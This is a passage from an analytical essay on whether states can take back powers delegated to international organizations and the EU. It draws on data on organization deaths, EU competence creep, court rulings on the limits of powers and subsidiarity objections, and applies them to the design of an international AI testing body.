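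*Global Governance Unbound?* argues that such growth is hard to roll back, because staff with new expertise and countries that benefit from the growth will defend it. Liu's finding that climate hiring fell after 2016 in a group of US-led organizations, including the IMF, does not fit well with this argument. The number of climate papers at the IMF was still increasing in 2018. Perhaps the people it hired in 2015 and 2016 were still publishing two years later, or perhaps the IMF differed from the rest of the group. The papers end too early to settle it.

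### What the treaties allow

Job postings and staff papers don't measure an organization's power. Critics mostly fear an AI body that can order a company to withdraw a model, rather than one whose staff write about unemployment.

Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues come closer to measuring power by coding treaties, protocols and similar documents to score the formal authority of 76 international organizations since 1950. They distinguish general-purpose organizations, such as the EU, from task-specific ones, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). One would expect task-specific bodies to widen their scope less, because their members agreed to solve a particular problem without committing to a wider community.

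The scores Liu reproduces for two task-specific bodies, the WHO and UNESCO, fit this expectation, though two organizations can't establish a general rule about narrow and broad bodies. Their formal scope stayed nearly constant over decades, but in the last ten years of that period their job postings spread across many fields outside it, including telecommunications at UNESCO.

Staff at organizations with a narrow task do seem to work on fewer subjects. In Liu's data, the World Trade Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization stick fairly closely to trade and transport, while the World Bank works in many fields. But these are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether the narrow organizations took on more subjects over time.

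Together, the formal and informal measures suggest that the powers listed in an organization's treaty can stay the same for decades while its work changes. Whether that is a problem depends on the work. Researching a new topic mostly takes staff time, but if an AI body's tests influence governments and customers, adding a new test puts new pressure on companies even when the treaty has not changed.

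### How often organizations end

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count of 561 international organizations that governments created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist. This contradicts the assumption of many scholars that international organizations almost never die.

The organizations that died lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within two decades of their founding. Deaths rose around the two world wars and again at the end of the Cold War. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to die than others, and bodies with global membership were much less likely to die than regional ones. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 31 survived the First World War and its aftermath. The longest-lasting of these were mainly technical bodies open to all countries, such as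 the Universal Postal Union.

Only four of the 218 organizations ended because their founding treaty expired. Most founding treaties set no end date, so the low count is better evidence that governments rarely use time limits than that time limits don't work.

The count leaves out organizations created by other organizations, which make up most of today's international bodies. It therefore excludes EU agencies and offices inside the UN, and would also exclude an AI office that the UN set up under its own authority.

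Debre and Dijkstra studied a mostly random sample of 150 organizations to find out which designs survive. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another organization. Staff size was the only feature that significantly predicted death, and organizations with more than 50 staff lasted longer. They suggest that a large staff can broker compromises among members and fight for its own survival.

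They had expected flexible treaties to help organizations survive, but found that flexibility made no difference. Their measure of flexibility combined withdrawal clauses, vague mandates, majority voting, and a single yes-or-no category for amendment procedures or sunset clauses, so the result doesn't show the effect of sunset clauses alone.

The finding about staff has two weaknesses. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that had ended. They classed an organization as small when they found no sign of a sizable staff in the literature, which could exaggerate the link between having few staff and ending. They also accept that the cause may run the other way, since governments invest in the organizations they want to keep.

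Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, examined a larger set of 534 organizations. They classed an organization as major if it had a large membership, strong institutions such as a court, or at least 50 staff, and as dead only if it did not continue under another name or inside another organization.

| Type of organization | Number since 1815 | Dead |
|---|---|---|
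| At least 300 staff | 49 | 1 (2%) |
| At least 50 staff | 126 | 6 (5%) |
| At least half of all states as members | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| Strong institutions | 45 | 6 (13%) |
| Major (50 staff, half of all states or strong institutions) | 153 | 16 (10%) |
| Minor (none of these) | 381 | 124 (33%) |

When the researchers checked individual cases by hand, the number of dead major organizations rose from 16 to 21. They say some of these are borderline.

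An AI testing body with a hundred engineers would be in a group where about one organization in twenty has ceased to exist in two centuries. This is a crude forecast, because organizations in the group do very different kinds of work. Debre and Dijkstra also found that few bodies cross the 50-staff line in either direction after their first years. Governments that want to be able to close an AI body would therefore do well to consider this when they decide its size.

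### Where the work goes

Four in ten international organizations have ended, which seems to contradict the idea that functions moved to a higher level never return. Critics of centralization might therefore appear to have little to worry about.

An organization can die while its function stays at the international level. Of the 218 dead organizations, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. Members dissolved about 110 others outright or let them lapse or expire, which is a fifth of all 561 organizations. The share that died with no successor is similar in the other two datasets, at 24 percent in the sample of 150 and 26 percent in the set of 534.

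Even these figures probably overstate how often the international work itself stopped. The 21 dead major organizations on Dijkstra and Debre's list include the League of Nations, the International Institute of Agriculture, the International Office of Public Hygiene and the International Refugee Organization. Governments gave much of their work to the UN, its food and agriculture agency, the WHO and the UN refugee agency respectively. The list also includes the Organization for European Economic Cooperation, which became the OECD. In their 2020 paper, Debre and Dijkstra treated that case as a replacement and wrote that it would be wrong to call the organization dead.

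Some functions on the list did leave the international level. Two organizations, one for coffee and one for satellites, were privatized. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet bloc's economic council ended because the bloc collapsed. The clearest case of a function returning to a state is the Inter-Allied Rhineland High Commission, which governed occupied German territory after the First World War until the occupation ended. It is a poor model for AI because Germany had not given up the function voluntarily.

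Technical organizations are the most relevant group for AI. They are less likely to end than others, and those that do are more likely to have a successor or merge into another organization, while security organizations tend to end outright. The persistence of technical organizations makes sense, because countries need compatible postal systems and radio frequencies whoever is in charge of them. If testing AI models turned out to be useful, governments that grew tired of one testing body would probably create another.

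None of these datasets records whether a function went back to national governments. Liu's postings come only from organizations that are still hiring, so organizations that have died drop out. The formal authority scores describe what an organization may do, and Dijkstra and Debre point out that only 2 of the 76 organizations scored by Hooghe and Marks's team have died. The death counts can follow an organization to its successor, but they don't track individual tasks, so they would miss a case where a surviving organization gave one task back to its member states.

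A function can also be stuck at an organization that no longer performs it. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organizations are functioning. The rest are dead or are what Gray calls "zombies", which keep operating without making progress on their mandates. A zombie is bad for everyone in this debate, because its members have neither a working common body nor a clear decision returning the task to them. The UN's thousands of mandates with no end date raise a similar problem inside a functioning organization.

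### Members that leave

A single government can also take a function back by leaving the organization, as Britain did with Euratom, and the organization carries on without it. *Global Governance Unbound?* cites research by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas finding that such exits are rare. Some exits are much harder than others. Debre and Dijkstra contrast Burundi's departure from the International Criminal Court with Britain's from the EU, which was far more complicated because the EU did much more for its members.

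In January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave dozens of international bodies. The data on hiring stop in 2024 and the data on organizations' deaths in 2014 or 2015, so they can't show what followed. Even up-to-date death counts would be a poor guide to the effects, because Dijkstra and Debre count an organization as alive as long as it has three members, a secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. An organization could lose the United States, most of its budget and half its staff and still meet that definition.

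Liu's results suggest a better sign to look for. When the largest economy leaves an organization, the next largest becomes its leading state, and the staff should start to follow that country's priorities. If the United States left a body open to all UN members, the new leading state would be China. The United States would regain the freedom to act alone, and the organization would go on working for the remaining members, on an agenda that Washington could no longer do much to influence.

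## The European Union's record of taking on and giving back powers

The EU's record shows what happened to individual tasks within an organization that survived. Scholars have documented the tasks the EU took on, and between 2012 and 2018 the British government, the Dutch government and the European Commission each examined whether the EU was doing things it should leave to its member states.

National governments can regain a function from the EU to different degrees. They can regain the power itself, meaning the legal right to make rules in a field. They can regain the use of the power, when the EU keeps the right to legislate but repeals its law or stops passing new ones. Or they can regain only the administration, when national officials apply rules that the EU still writes. People who say the EU never gives anything back usually mean the power itself, while those who disagree are often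 thinking of its use or administration.

### Six ways to grow

The Lisbon Treaty barred the EU from harmonizing national laws under its powers over education, health and culture. Garben explains that these bars can be bypassed because each one restricts only the treaty article it belongs to. The EU can't harmonize health care under its health power, but it can pass a law with large effects on health care under its single-market power. It did this with the Patients' Rights Directive, which lets patients get treatment in another member state and claim money back at home. Such indirect legislation is the form of competence creep that people complain about most.

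Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the EU act towards any treaty objective where the treaties supply no specific power, which looks even more open-ended. But it requires unanimity, and since the Lisbon Treaty it can't be used to harmonize laws where the treaties rule that out. Between then and 2017, the EU used it for only around 14 minor acts, so these limits seem to have worked.

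Court judgments can bring a field under EU law without any legislation. In the Bosman case, the Court of Justice applied the free movement of workers to professional football, although several governments had argued that sport was a national matter. The transfer system had to change as a result. Trade agreements can have a similar effect. Under the EU's agreement with Singapore, member states keep their powers over public order and security, but they must not use them in ways that make the trade commitments redundant.

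Garben's other three routes depend mostly on governments. Soft law includes common targets, such as those in employment policy, against which governments compare their results. Economic governance is more forceful. The conditions on rescue loans to Cyprus, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Portugal, Romania and Spain covered health care, education, pensions and wage-setting, which mostly lie outside the EU's competences. The last route is parallel integration, where governments sign a separate treaty, as euro countries did to create their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism.

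Treaty reformers have focused mostly on indirect legislation, which Garben considers the least worrying of the six because legislators vote on it and national parliaments can object. Garben adds that the Court has often struck down national rules in a field before the EU legislates there. In those cases the states had already lost control, and without an EU law there might be no rule at all.

Garben also thinks the usual picture of a predatory EU understates the responsibility of national governments. Ministers can present a reform they wanted anyway as an EU obligation. They can also choose not to defend a national rule in court when they would be happy to lose it.

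This is a good argument about democracy, but the ranking changes if the six are judged by how hard they are to reverse. A loan condition has little force once the country no longer needs the money, and governments have followed only a minority of the EU's annual economic recommendations. A directive stays in force until the Commission proposes its repeal and a qualified majority agrees. A judgment that interprets the treaties is even harder to undo. So indirect legislation is the most democratic of the six and also one of the harder ones to reverse. If members of an AI body distrust informal guidance and insist on voting for binding rules, they may find the rules much harder to drop than the guidance would have been.

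### Growth after Maastricht

In *What Does the European Union Do?*, Alesina, Angeloni and Schuknecht (2001) built indicators of EU policy-making in a range of fields. They found that its extent and intensity had increased sharply over 30 years, though faster in some fields than in others.

The Maastricht Treaty had provoked a strong reaction against centralization. Pollack (2000), in *The End of Creeping Competence?*, used budgetary and regulatory data to examine whether centralization had slowed after its long rise. Governments had put strict limits on EU spending, and spending growth slowed, but the EU continued to regulate across a wide range of fields.

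The difference makes sense because every government has to agree to the EU's spending ceiling and knows what it pays in, while a regulation costs the EU itself very little. Companies and national authorities bear most of the cost of complying. Similarly, governments that rely on a tight budget to contain an AI body would limit how many models its staff can test, but would do little to limit the paperwork it can require from companies.

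Pollack's regulatory data show how active the EU was, and much of that activity may have used powers that governments had openly granted, some of them at Maastricht. The data are better evidence that the EU's activity kept growing than that this growth was competence creep.

Budget cuts don't necessarily fall on the work that least belongs at EU level either. *The balance of power over the EU budget* (2015), from the Swedish government research institute SIEPS, describes heavy pressure to cut EU spending after the financial crisis. Governments protected agriculture and regional funds, so the cuts fell on public goods, which had wide support but weaker defenders. The protection wasn't complete, since public goods still grew from 9 to 13 percent of budget commitments in the 2014–2020 plan. But if governments shrink a body by cutting its budget, the first tasks to go will be those with the fewest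 beneficiaries in a position to complain.

### The legal ways back

EU members can take back a power by amending the treaties under Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires every member's agreement. They have amended the treaties several times, but never to take back a whole policy field.

Article 2(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU offers an easier way to return powers in shared fields, because member states can legislate again to the extent that the EU decides to stop exercising its competence. An ordinary repeal therefore reopens the field to national law, and a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty notes that the Council can ask the Commission to propose one. The Dutch government's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2018), a letter from the foreign minister to parliament, calls this "de-activating" a power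 and points out that it also works where the EU only supports national policy.

The EU keeps the power after de-activation, so a later majority can use it again. The treaties' rules on free movement and competition also still apply, so a government that writes its own rules after an EU repeal may lose in court if its rules obstruct trade.

### Three searches for powers to return

The Dutch coalition that took office in 2012 had promised to propose policy areas to hand back to national governments. Every ministry consulted experts and interest groups and reviewed the existing and expected EU rules in its field, looking for matters that the EU should leave to its members and rules that went further than necessary. The resulting *Inventarisatie EU-regelgeving op subsidiariteit en proportionaliteit* lists 54 points for action and nine general recommendations. One recommendation is that the Commission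 should avoid proposals with only an indirect link to their legal basis ("creeping competences"). Another is that it should avoid even non-binding recommendations in fields where it can't legislate, which would limit the soft-law route that Garben describes.

In the Dutch government's covering letter, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2013), Frans Timmermans, then the foreign minister, wrote that the time of an ever closer union in every possible field was over. But narrowing the EU's competences or negotiating opt-outs would require treaty change, which the government considered neither feasible nor desirable. It preferred to revise individual laws and to agree with the next Commission on subjects that the Commission would leave alone for a while. Emerson (2013), in *The Dutch wish-list for a lighter regulatory touch from the EU*, observed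 that the Dutch, unlike the British, made no mention of treaty change. This is slightly inaccurate, since the letter mentions treaty change in order to reject it.

The resulting list is modest. Of its first twenty points, only about three mainly seek changes to a law already in force (on trade statistics, construction products and family reunification), and none seeks a repeal. Most oppose something the EU had proposed or was considering, such as a tax on financial transactions or rules on disaster insurance. The ministries' consultations also found much explicit support for EU rules.

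This approach is better at stopping new laws than at undoing old ones, and a proposal that governments have stopped can come back. A proposed soil directive was among the 54 points. The Commission withdrew it in 2014, but in 2025 the EU adopted a law on soil monitoring.

The British review was much larger. William Hague, the foreign secretary, launched it in 2012, and government departments wrote 32 reports on how the EU's powers affected Britain. They drew on about 2,300 submissions and on seminars in Britain, Brussels and elsewhere. The governing coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats disagreed about Europe, so it decided at the outset that the review would make no recommendations. David Lidington, the Europe minister, defended this decision to the House of Lords EU Committee, saying that recommendations would have produced either a shopping list that only some ministers agreed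 with or a lowest common denominator. His evidence is in the committee's *Review of the Balance of Competences* (2015).

Ministers would not draw conclusions from the reports, but outside researchers did. Emerson, Blockmans and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, found no case in either the first or the second set of reports for returning any competence as the treaties define it. They accepted that the EU might do better to change or drop individual laws.

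This finding is weakened by gaps in the evidence submitted. William Wallace, a Liberal Democrat minister who worked on the review, told the Lords that the government had heard "rather little from the Eurosceptic side", in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015). A Conservative colleague had told him that Eurosceptics weren't interested in evidence. Renison, in *Balance of Competences Review is not a full assessment of Britain's EU relationship*, wrote that hardened sceptics had expected a technocratic sham from the start. On either account, their views are underrepresented in the record. The most negative evidence from business came from associations of small firms, few of which exported, and Lidington said that small firms and consumers had been hard to reach.

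The House of Lords EU Committee's *Review of the Balance of Competences between the UK and EU* (2015) praises the 32 reports but faults ministers for dropping a commitment to draw them together. The committee's chairman, Lord Boswell, saw no point in spending up to £5 million on an excellent review and then burying it. Lidington had told the committee that the government had only ever promised to decide later. The review had found little demand for the return of any particular power, but fifteen months after the committee reported, 52 percent of British voters chose to leave the EU, which meant taking back all of them.

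The Commission's own search grew out of a 2017 paper on the EU's future, which included "doing less more efficiently" among its five scenarios. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, set up a task force to explore that scenario. Its tasks included identifying policy areas that the EU could re-delegate or definitively return to member states. The task force's report, the European Commission's *Active Subsidiarity* (2018), named none. The members saw "EU value added in all existing areas of activity" and wanted more EU action on security, defence and migration.

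The task force's membership might explain its conclusions. Timmermans, by then the Commission's first vice-president, chaired it. Three members came from the national parliaments of Austria, Bulgaria and Estonia, and three from the European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities. The European Parliament could have sent three members but sent none. The Dutch government remarked that the task force was somewhat unrepresentative, that the Council and the member states had not been invited to take part, and that it had not recommended returning any powers even though this had been part of its assignment.

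The task force's membership probably explains less of its conclusion than it seems to. As a Commission vice-president, Timmermans had an obvious interest in concluding that the EU does nothing superfluous, but he had also signed the Dutch list five years earlier. Another member, Jaak Madison, was deputy chairman of the Conservative People's Party of Estonia, a nationalist party critical of the EU. The European Parliament did not take part, but it has usually favoured a stronger EU, so its representatives would probably not have argued for returning powers.

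The task force's method is easier to criticize. It met seven times in about six months. Members and outside organizations sent in many examples of EU laws that they thought intrusive or badly designed. The task force put these in an annex, saying they were too many and too varied to assess. It therefore concluded that no powers should be returned without examining what people wanted back.

"Value added" is also an easy test to pass. The EU can add value somewhere in a field while also doing plenty there that national governments could do well enough themselves, and subsidiarity is about whether they could. The task force accepted that a review might lead the EU to repeal individual laws, which is one form of de-activation, but it left that review to the Commission. The Commission's follow-up, as summarized by the Dutch government (2018), was mostly a promise to look harder at subsidiarity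 when evaluating existing laws.

Some evidence supports the view that no whole field needed returning. A British government with a strong Eurosceptic wing, a Dutch government that wanted a more modest EU, and a task force under the Commission all examined the EU's powers, with different motives, and none named a treaty-level power to hand back. That is decent evidence that organized interests and most governments didn't want whole fields returned. It is much weaker evidence about individual laws, because the Dutch reviewed only a sample of them and the task force did not assess them.

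It also can't show whether people were content or, in Pierson's sense, locked in, because the businesses and ministries that answered these consultations had spent decades adapting to EU rules.

### What has gone back

Defenders of the EU often cite competition policy as an example of the EU giving back powers. Until 2004, a company that wanted an exemption from the EU's ban on restrictive agreements had to apply to the Commission, the only body that could grant one. A 2003 regulation ended that system and let national competition authorities and courts apply the EU's rules in full. National authorities now handle about 85 percent of cases.

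The EU gave back only the administration of its rules, though. It still writes them, and the Commission can take a case away from national authorities by opening proceedings itself. Where an agreement may affect trade between member states, national authorities have to apply EU law and can't use national law to ban one that EU law allows. The reform may even have strengthened the EU's position, since more than two dozen national agencies now enforce its law. In 2018 the EU also legislated on the powers and resources that those agencies must have.

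This kind of return is still useful because it keeps staff and expertise in national hands. Britain lacked both in nuclear safeguards when it left Euratom. An AI body that designed tests and left national institutes to run them would make a later return of powers much easier, even if it never gave up any authority over the tests.

National governments have regained some control over the growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. The EU approves GM crops for cultivation across its territory, but for years its members could not agree on approvals. A 2015 directive let each government restrict or ban the growing of an approved crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, even if the EU's scientific assessment had found the crop safe. By that autumn, 17 governments, and regions in two other countries, had asked companies to exclude their territory.

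The EU kept the approval procedure, the safety assessment and the rules on trade in GM products. When the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported food and animal feed, the European Parliament rejected it, partly out of concern for the single market. The opt-out was politically possible for growing crops because fields, unlike food, do not cross borders. AI models are closer to food in this respect. A government that wanted to opt out of common AI rules would be proposing to allow models its neighbours had refused, or to refuse models they had allowed, and they would have reason to object.

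The 2015 directive also came about because the common procedure was deadlocked. Scharpf's trap meant that the members could neither run the policy together nor let each other decide separately, and they chose a partial exit only after well over a decade of quarrels.

Brexit is the clearest case in which the powers themselves went back, all of them together, though not all to the government that had given them up. Before Britain left, the House of Lords EU Committee's *Brexit 'a fundamental challenge' to the future of the UK* pointed out that powers over fisheries, agriculture and environmental protection would by default go to Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast rather than Westminster, because Britain had devolved those subjects while the EU was regulating them. In 2020, despite strong objections from Scotland and Wales, Westminster passed an internal market law that limits the practical effect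 of differing rules in the four nations.

A state may also regain a power and make little use of it. When Britain left, it copied EU law into its own law, and it has kept most of it. Northern Ireland still applies many EU rules on goods, although British ministers no longer sit in the Council that adopts them. Wallace had told the Lords in the 2015 debate that bodies such as the OECD and the World Health Organization would go on constraining Britain outside the EU.

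For a member that stays in the EU, the realistic hope is that the EU will cut back its own laws. Political scientists call this policy dismantling, which means reducing the number of policies or instruments in a field or weakening them. Viviane Gravey and Andrew Jordan asked in a 2016 article whether the EU has a "reverse gear", and examined environmental laws that critics had wanted to cut since the early 1990s. They found that the EU can dismantle its policies, but that being targeted didn't predict very well what happened to a law. Some of the laws became weaker, while others stayed the same or became stronger. Reopening a law lets its supporters try to improve it as well as letting its opponents try to cut it, which may be why governments sometimes don't reopen laws they dislike.

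Since then the EU has cut back its laws more openly. In 2025 the Commission began proposing "omnibus" laws, each of which amends several existing laws at once in the name of simplification. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is part of this programme. Early in 2026 the EU adopted another omnibus, which reduced its rules on sustainability reporting and its law requiring large companies to check their suppliers for human rights and environmental abuses. The supplier law now applies to companies with more than 5,000 employees, up from 1,000. The omnibus also deleted an EU-wide rule on civil liability, so national law again determines when victims can sue.

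These cuts show that the EU can reach the qualified majority needed for repeal, at least when the Commission itself wants the change. They also fit Pierson's account fairly well. The EU had passed the supplier law only in 2024, and no company yet had to comply with it, so few people had come to rely on it.

National governments regained some use of the power, but less than the size of the cuts suggests. The Commission's proposal for the supplier law also lengthened the list of provisions that national laws may not exceed. Where the EU sets a maximum as well as a minimum, a lighter EU law reduces companies' obligations without giving national governments more room to set their own rules. A government that wanted stricter supplier checks could have less freedom after the simplification than before.

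According to a Dutch summary published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the Commission has also promised to give more weight to subsidiarity when drafting new laws and to make better use of evaluation and sunset clauses. The Dutch government had asked for such clauses in its 2013 list.

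## How courts and parliaments have policed lists of powers

Governments rarely take a power back from the EU, so it matters a lot whether the treaties' limits stop the EU from taking powers it was not given. The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that goes beyond the treaties, and national parliaments can object to draft laws. American and international judges have also had to decide how broadly to read a list of powers.

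### Tobacco and the single market

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the main legal basis of the EU's AI Act, covers measures "which have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". This wording specifies a goal but not a subject, so the EU can use it to harmonize national laws on almost anything that companies trade. Many of the EU's most significant powers are defined by goals in this way, as de Búrca (2005) noted in *Limiting EU Powers*.

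In 1998 the EU used this power, then under a different article number, to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty's health article ruled out harmonizing national health laws, and Germany, which had voted against the ban, argued that the EU had presented a health law as a market law. The Court annulled the whole directive in October 2000. The judges accepted that differing national rules on newspaper advertisements might stop papers from crossing borders, but found that banning tobacco advertisements on posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema screens did nothing to help trade. They held that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the market, since such a power would be incompatible with conferral.

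The judgment still allowed health to be a decisive reason for passing a law, provided the law really removed an obstacle to trade or an appreciable distortion of competition. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower ban, which covered the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany sued again, arguing that local papers rarely leave the country, and lost in 2006. The Court also upheld tar limits in 2002, even for cigarettes made in the EU for export outside it, a ban on most oral tobacco in 2004, and a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2016.

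The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has called this case law a "drafting guide". Van den Brink cites him in *Towards an Ever Clearer Division of Authority between the European Union* and argues that the 2000 judgment weakened control over the EU's powers by letting lawmakers use a power for aims other than the one it was designed for. This criticism is a little harsh, since the 2003 law did leave out posters, ashtrays and cinemas. For those, the EU adopted only a non-binding recommendation, in December 2002, that governments restrict such advertising themselves. This fits Garben's warning that growth in the EU's powers, when blocked in one form, may move into another.

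### The American commerce power

The US Constitution's commerce clause looks tighter because it names a subject. It lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1941 the federal government penalized Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, for growing 239 bushels of wheat above a federal quota. Filburn objected that wheat for the farm's own use never entered commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the penalty. The Court reasoned that one farmer's wheat made no difference to the national market, but if many farmers grew their own, they would buy less and the price would fall. By this reasoning Congress could regulate almost any activity with an economic side. For more than fifty years afterwards, the Court did not hold that any federal rule on private conduct went beyond the commerce power.

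The run ended with *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court voted five to four to strike down a law against carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that gun violence damages the economy by raising insurance costs and harming education. The majority replied that, on this reasoning, it was hard to think of anything Congress could not regulate.

Congress passed the law again the next year, limited to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, a condition nearly all guns meet. Lower courts upheld the new version. In 2005 the Supreme Court relied on *Wickard* to let the federal government ban home-grown medical marijuana. *Lopez* therefore made Congress redraft the law, but arguably constrained it less than the tobacco case had constrained the EU, which had to give up its ban on tobacco advertising on posters.

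In the United States, power has shifted back and forth between the centre and the states without any change to the constitutional text. De Búrca looked for a similar pattern in Europe, but as of 2005 there was none. Every treaty amendment since the 1950s had expanded the centre's powers, and the Court had never seriously curbed the EU's lawmakers except in the tobacco case.

### Pay

The EU can set minimum requirements for working conditions, but under Article 153(5) of the same treaty this power "shall not apply to pay, the right of association, the right to strike" or lock-outs. In 2022 the EU used the power to pass a directive on adequate minimum wages. Denmark, with Sweden's support, asked the Court to annul the directive, and seven other governments and the Commission joined the case to defend it (Court of Justice of the European Union, official notice of the judgment in *Case C-19/23*,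 2026).

The Court ruled in November 2025 that the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in how pay is determined, such as harmonizing parts of pay across countries or setting a guaranteed minimum wage at EU level. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-19/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the exclusion does not cover every measure that has some link with pay or some effect on its level, because then part of the EU's power over working conditions would have no substance. This is fair as far as it goes, since shorter hours or longer holidays also change what an hour of work costs.

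The judges found direct interference in two parts and annulled them. One listed criteria that governments had to consider when setting a statutory minimum wage, including purchasing power, wage growth and productivity. The other prohibited lowering a minimum wage that national law adjusts automatically by an index. The judges kept the rest, including the provisions on promoting collective bargaining.

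Denmark gained little from the annulment. It has no statutory minimum wage, so the annulled provisions had never applied to it, and the Court ordered it to pay two thirds of the defendants' costs.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the exclusion held. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had proposed annulling the whole directive because it regulated pay. Hurst's case note *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp* argues that the Court let the EU keep a "soft grasp" on minimum wages despite the exclusion, and a contributor to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2026) also thinks the judges read the exclusion too narrowly. Lo Faro's *Positive Integration, Not Competence Creep* (2026) defends the ruling as conservative.

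Lo Faro has a point, because the judges took the direct interference test from earlier case law rather than inventing a new way around the exclusion. But someone who reads only the treaty would not expect the EU to have a directive on minimum wages. In one respect, the exclusion was a firmer limit than the single-market wording. After the tobacco case, the EU could bring back much of its ban by tying it more closely to trade, but it can't bring back binding criteria for minimum wages by explaining them better, because the objection is to their content.

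American and European judges treated indirect effects in opposite ways. *Wickard* brought a farmer's wheat under the federal power because of its effect on commerce, while the minimum wage case left a measure within the EU's power despite its effect on pay. Both rulings had respectable reasons behind them, but both favoured the higher level of government. Anyone drafting an exclusion who cares about indirect effects should probably mention them in the text.

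### Subsidiarity in court

The Court has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. Judges can check a directive for the word "pay", but to apply subsidiarity they must compare how well 27 governments and the EU would handle a problem. That is mostly a political forecast, and they have been reluctant to second-guess it. In 1997 the Court upheld a directive on bank deposit guarantees, rejecting Germany's complaint that it did not explain why subsidiarity allowed it. The Court held that a law need not mention the principle by name.

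The EU can also pass the test every time by defining its aim as having common rules, since no government can achieve that aim alone.

A French case gives the Court a chance to deal with this. In August 2024 the National Assembly became the first national parliament to use the right, created by the Lisbon Treaty, to sue over breaches of subsidiarity. It challenged an EU regulation on asylum that obliges states to help members under migratory pressure by taking in applicants, paying money or giving other support. The French constitution lets 60 deputies start such a case without a majority. Marine Le Pen and 87 other deputies did so, and the government had to forward their case, according to Courthouse News.

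In June 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court to dismiss the action. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), Ćapeta considered four of the Assembly's five claims inadmissible because they did not concern subsidiarity. One of the four was that the EU had no power to pass the regulation at all. On the fifth claim, Ćapeta found the EU's reasons sound and thought the Assembly had offered nothing against them.

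Ćapeta also proposed a stricter approach, under which the Court would require lawmakers to give reasons specific to each law for why EU action is necessary, beyond a wish to harmonize. If the Court adopts this, lawmakers would find it harder to satisfy subsidiarity with standard wording, though they would presumably learn to write better justifications, as they did after the tobacco case. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court, and eucrim's *Case C-553/24* still showed no judgment in August 2026.

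### Yellow cards

National parliaments can also object before a law passes. They have eight weeks from receiving a draft to send a "reasoned opinion" that it breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, split evenly between the chambers if there are two. If objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for police and criminal justice matters, the Commission must review the draft (a "yellow card"). It can then keep, amend or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons. If objections reach a majority of the votes (an "orange card"), a majority in the European Parliament or 55 percent of the Council's members can stop the draft.

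By early 2018 national parliaments had sent reasoned opinions on 163 proposals, according to *Re-delegation of policy responsibility and delivering policies more efficiently*, a discussion paper by the Task Force on Subsidiarity, Proportionality and Doing Less More Efficiently. The paper found no clear pattern among them. The largest group, 27, concerned the single market and financial services. Only three proposals drew enough objections for a yellow card, and there has never been an orange card. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) still counted three in November 2025.

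The first yellow card came in 2012, over a draft regulation on the right to strike when companies operate across borders, known as Monti II. Because Article 153(5) excludes strikes, the Commission had based the draft on the catch-all Article 352. Parliaments fiercely criticized this choice, as van den Brink describes, and the Commission withdrew the draft. It denied any breach of subsidiarity and said the draft lacked political support. The draft probably did lack the support it needed, since Article 352 requires unanimity, so the card may only have hastened the withdrawal.

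The parliaments' second card, in 2013, was against the Commission's proposal for a European Public Prosecutor's Office to pursue fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept its proposal, but the governments could not agree unanimously, so 20 of them went ahead without the others in 2017. The parliaments' objections didn't stop the new body, but countries that disliked it could stay out.

The third yellow card was about posted workers, whom employers send temporarily to another country. In 2016 the Commission proposed that they should generally get the same pay as local workers. Fourteen chambers in 11 countries objected, mostly in central and eastern Europe, where many of these workers come from. The Commission kept the proposal, and the EU adopted the directive in 2018. The European Parliament lists this card as having had no effect, but it was a weak test of subsidiarity, because rules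 for workers who cross borders are a natural job for the EU and the objecting parliaments mainly feared that their companies would lose a cost advantage.

The procedure is also badly suited to preventing competence creep. Ćapeta (2026) recounts in *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta* that the governments designing it considered letting parliaments object that the EU lacked the power to act, but rejected the idea. So a parliament can formally object that its own government would do a job better, but not that the EU lacks the power to do it. In practice, parliaments often include the second objection in their opinions anyway. They can also object only to drafts, so the procedure doesn't cover laws whose scope grows through interpretation after they pass.

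The European Parliament is concerned that there is little evidence that the Commission significantly changes proposals in response to national parliaments' objections. Its resolution, passed by 337 votes to 245, asked for a 12-week deadline at the next treaty revision. An assembly of the parliaments' EU committees recommended lowering the "yellow card" threshold to a quarter of the votes. The Commission opposes this and says it would need a treaty change, Agence Europe reports in *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

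### A national court overrules the EU's court

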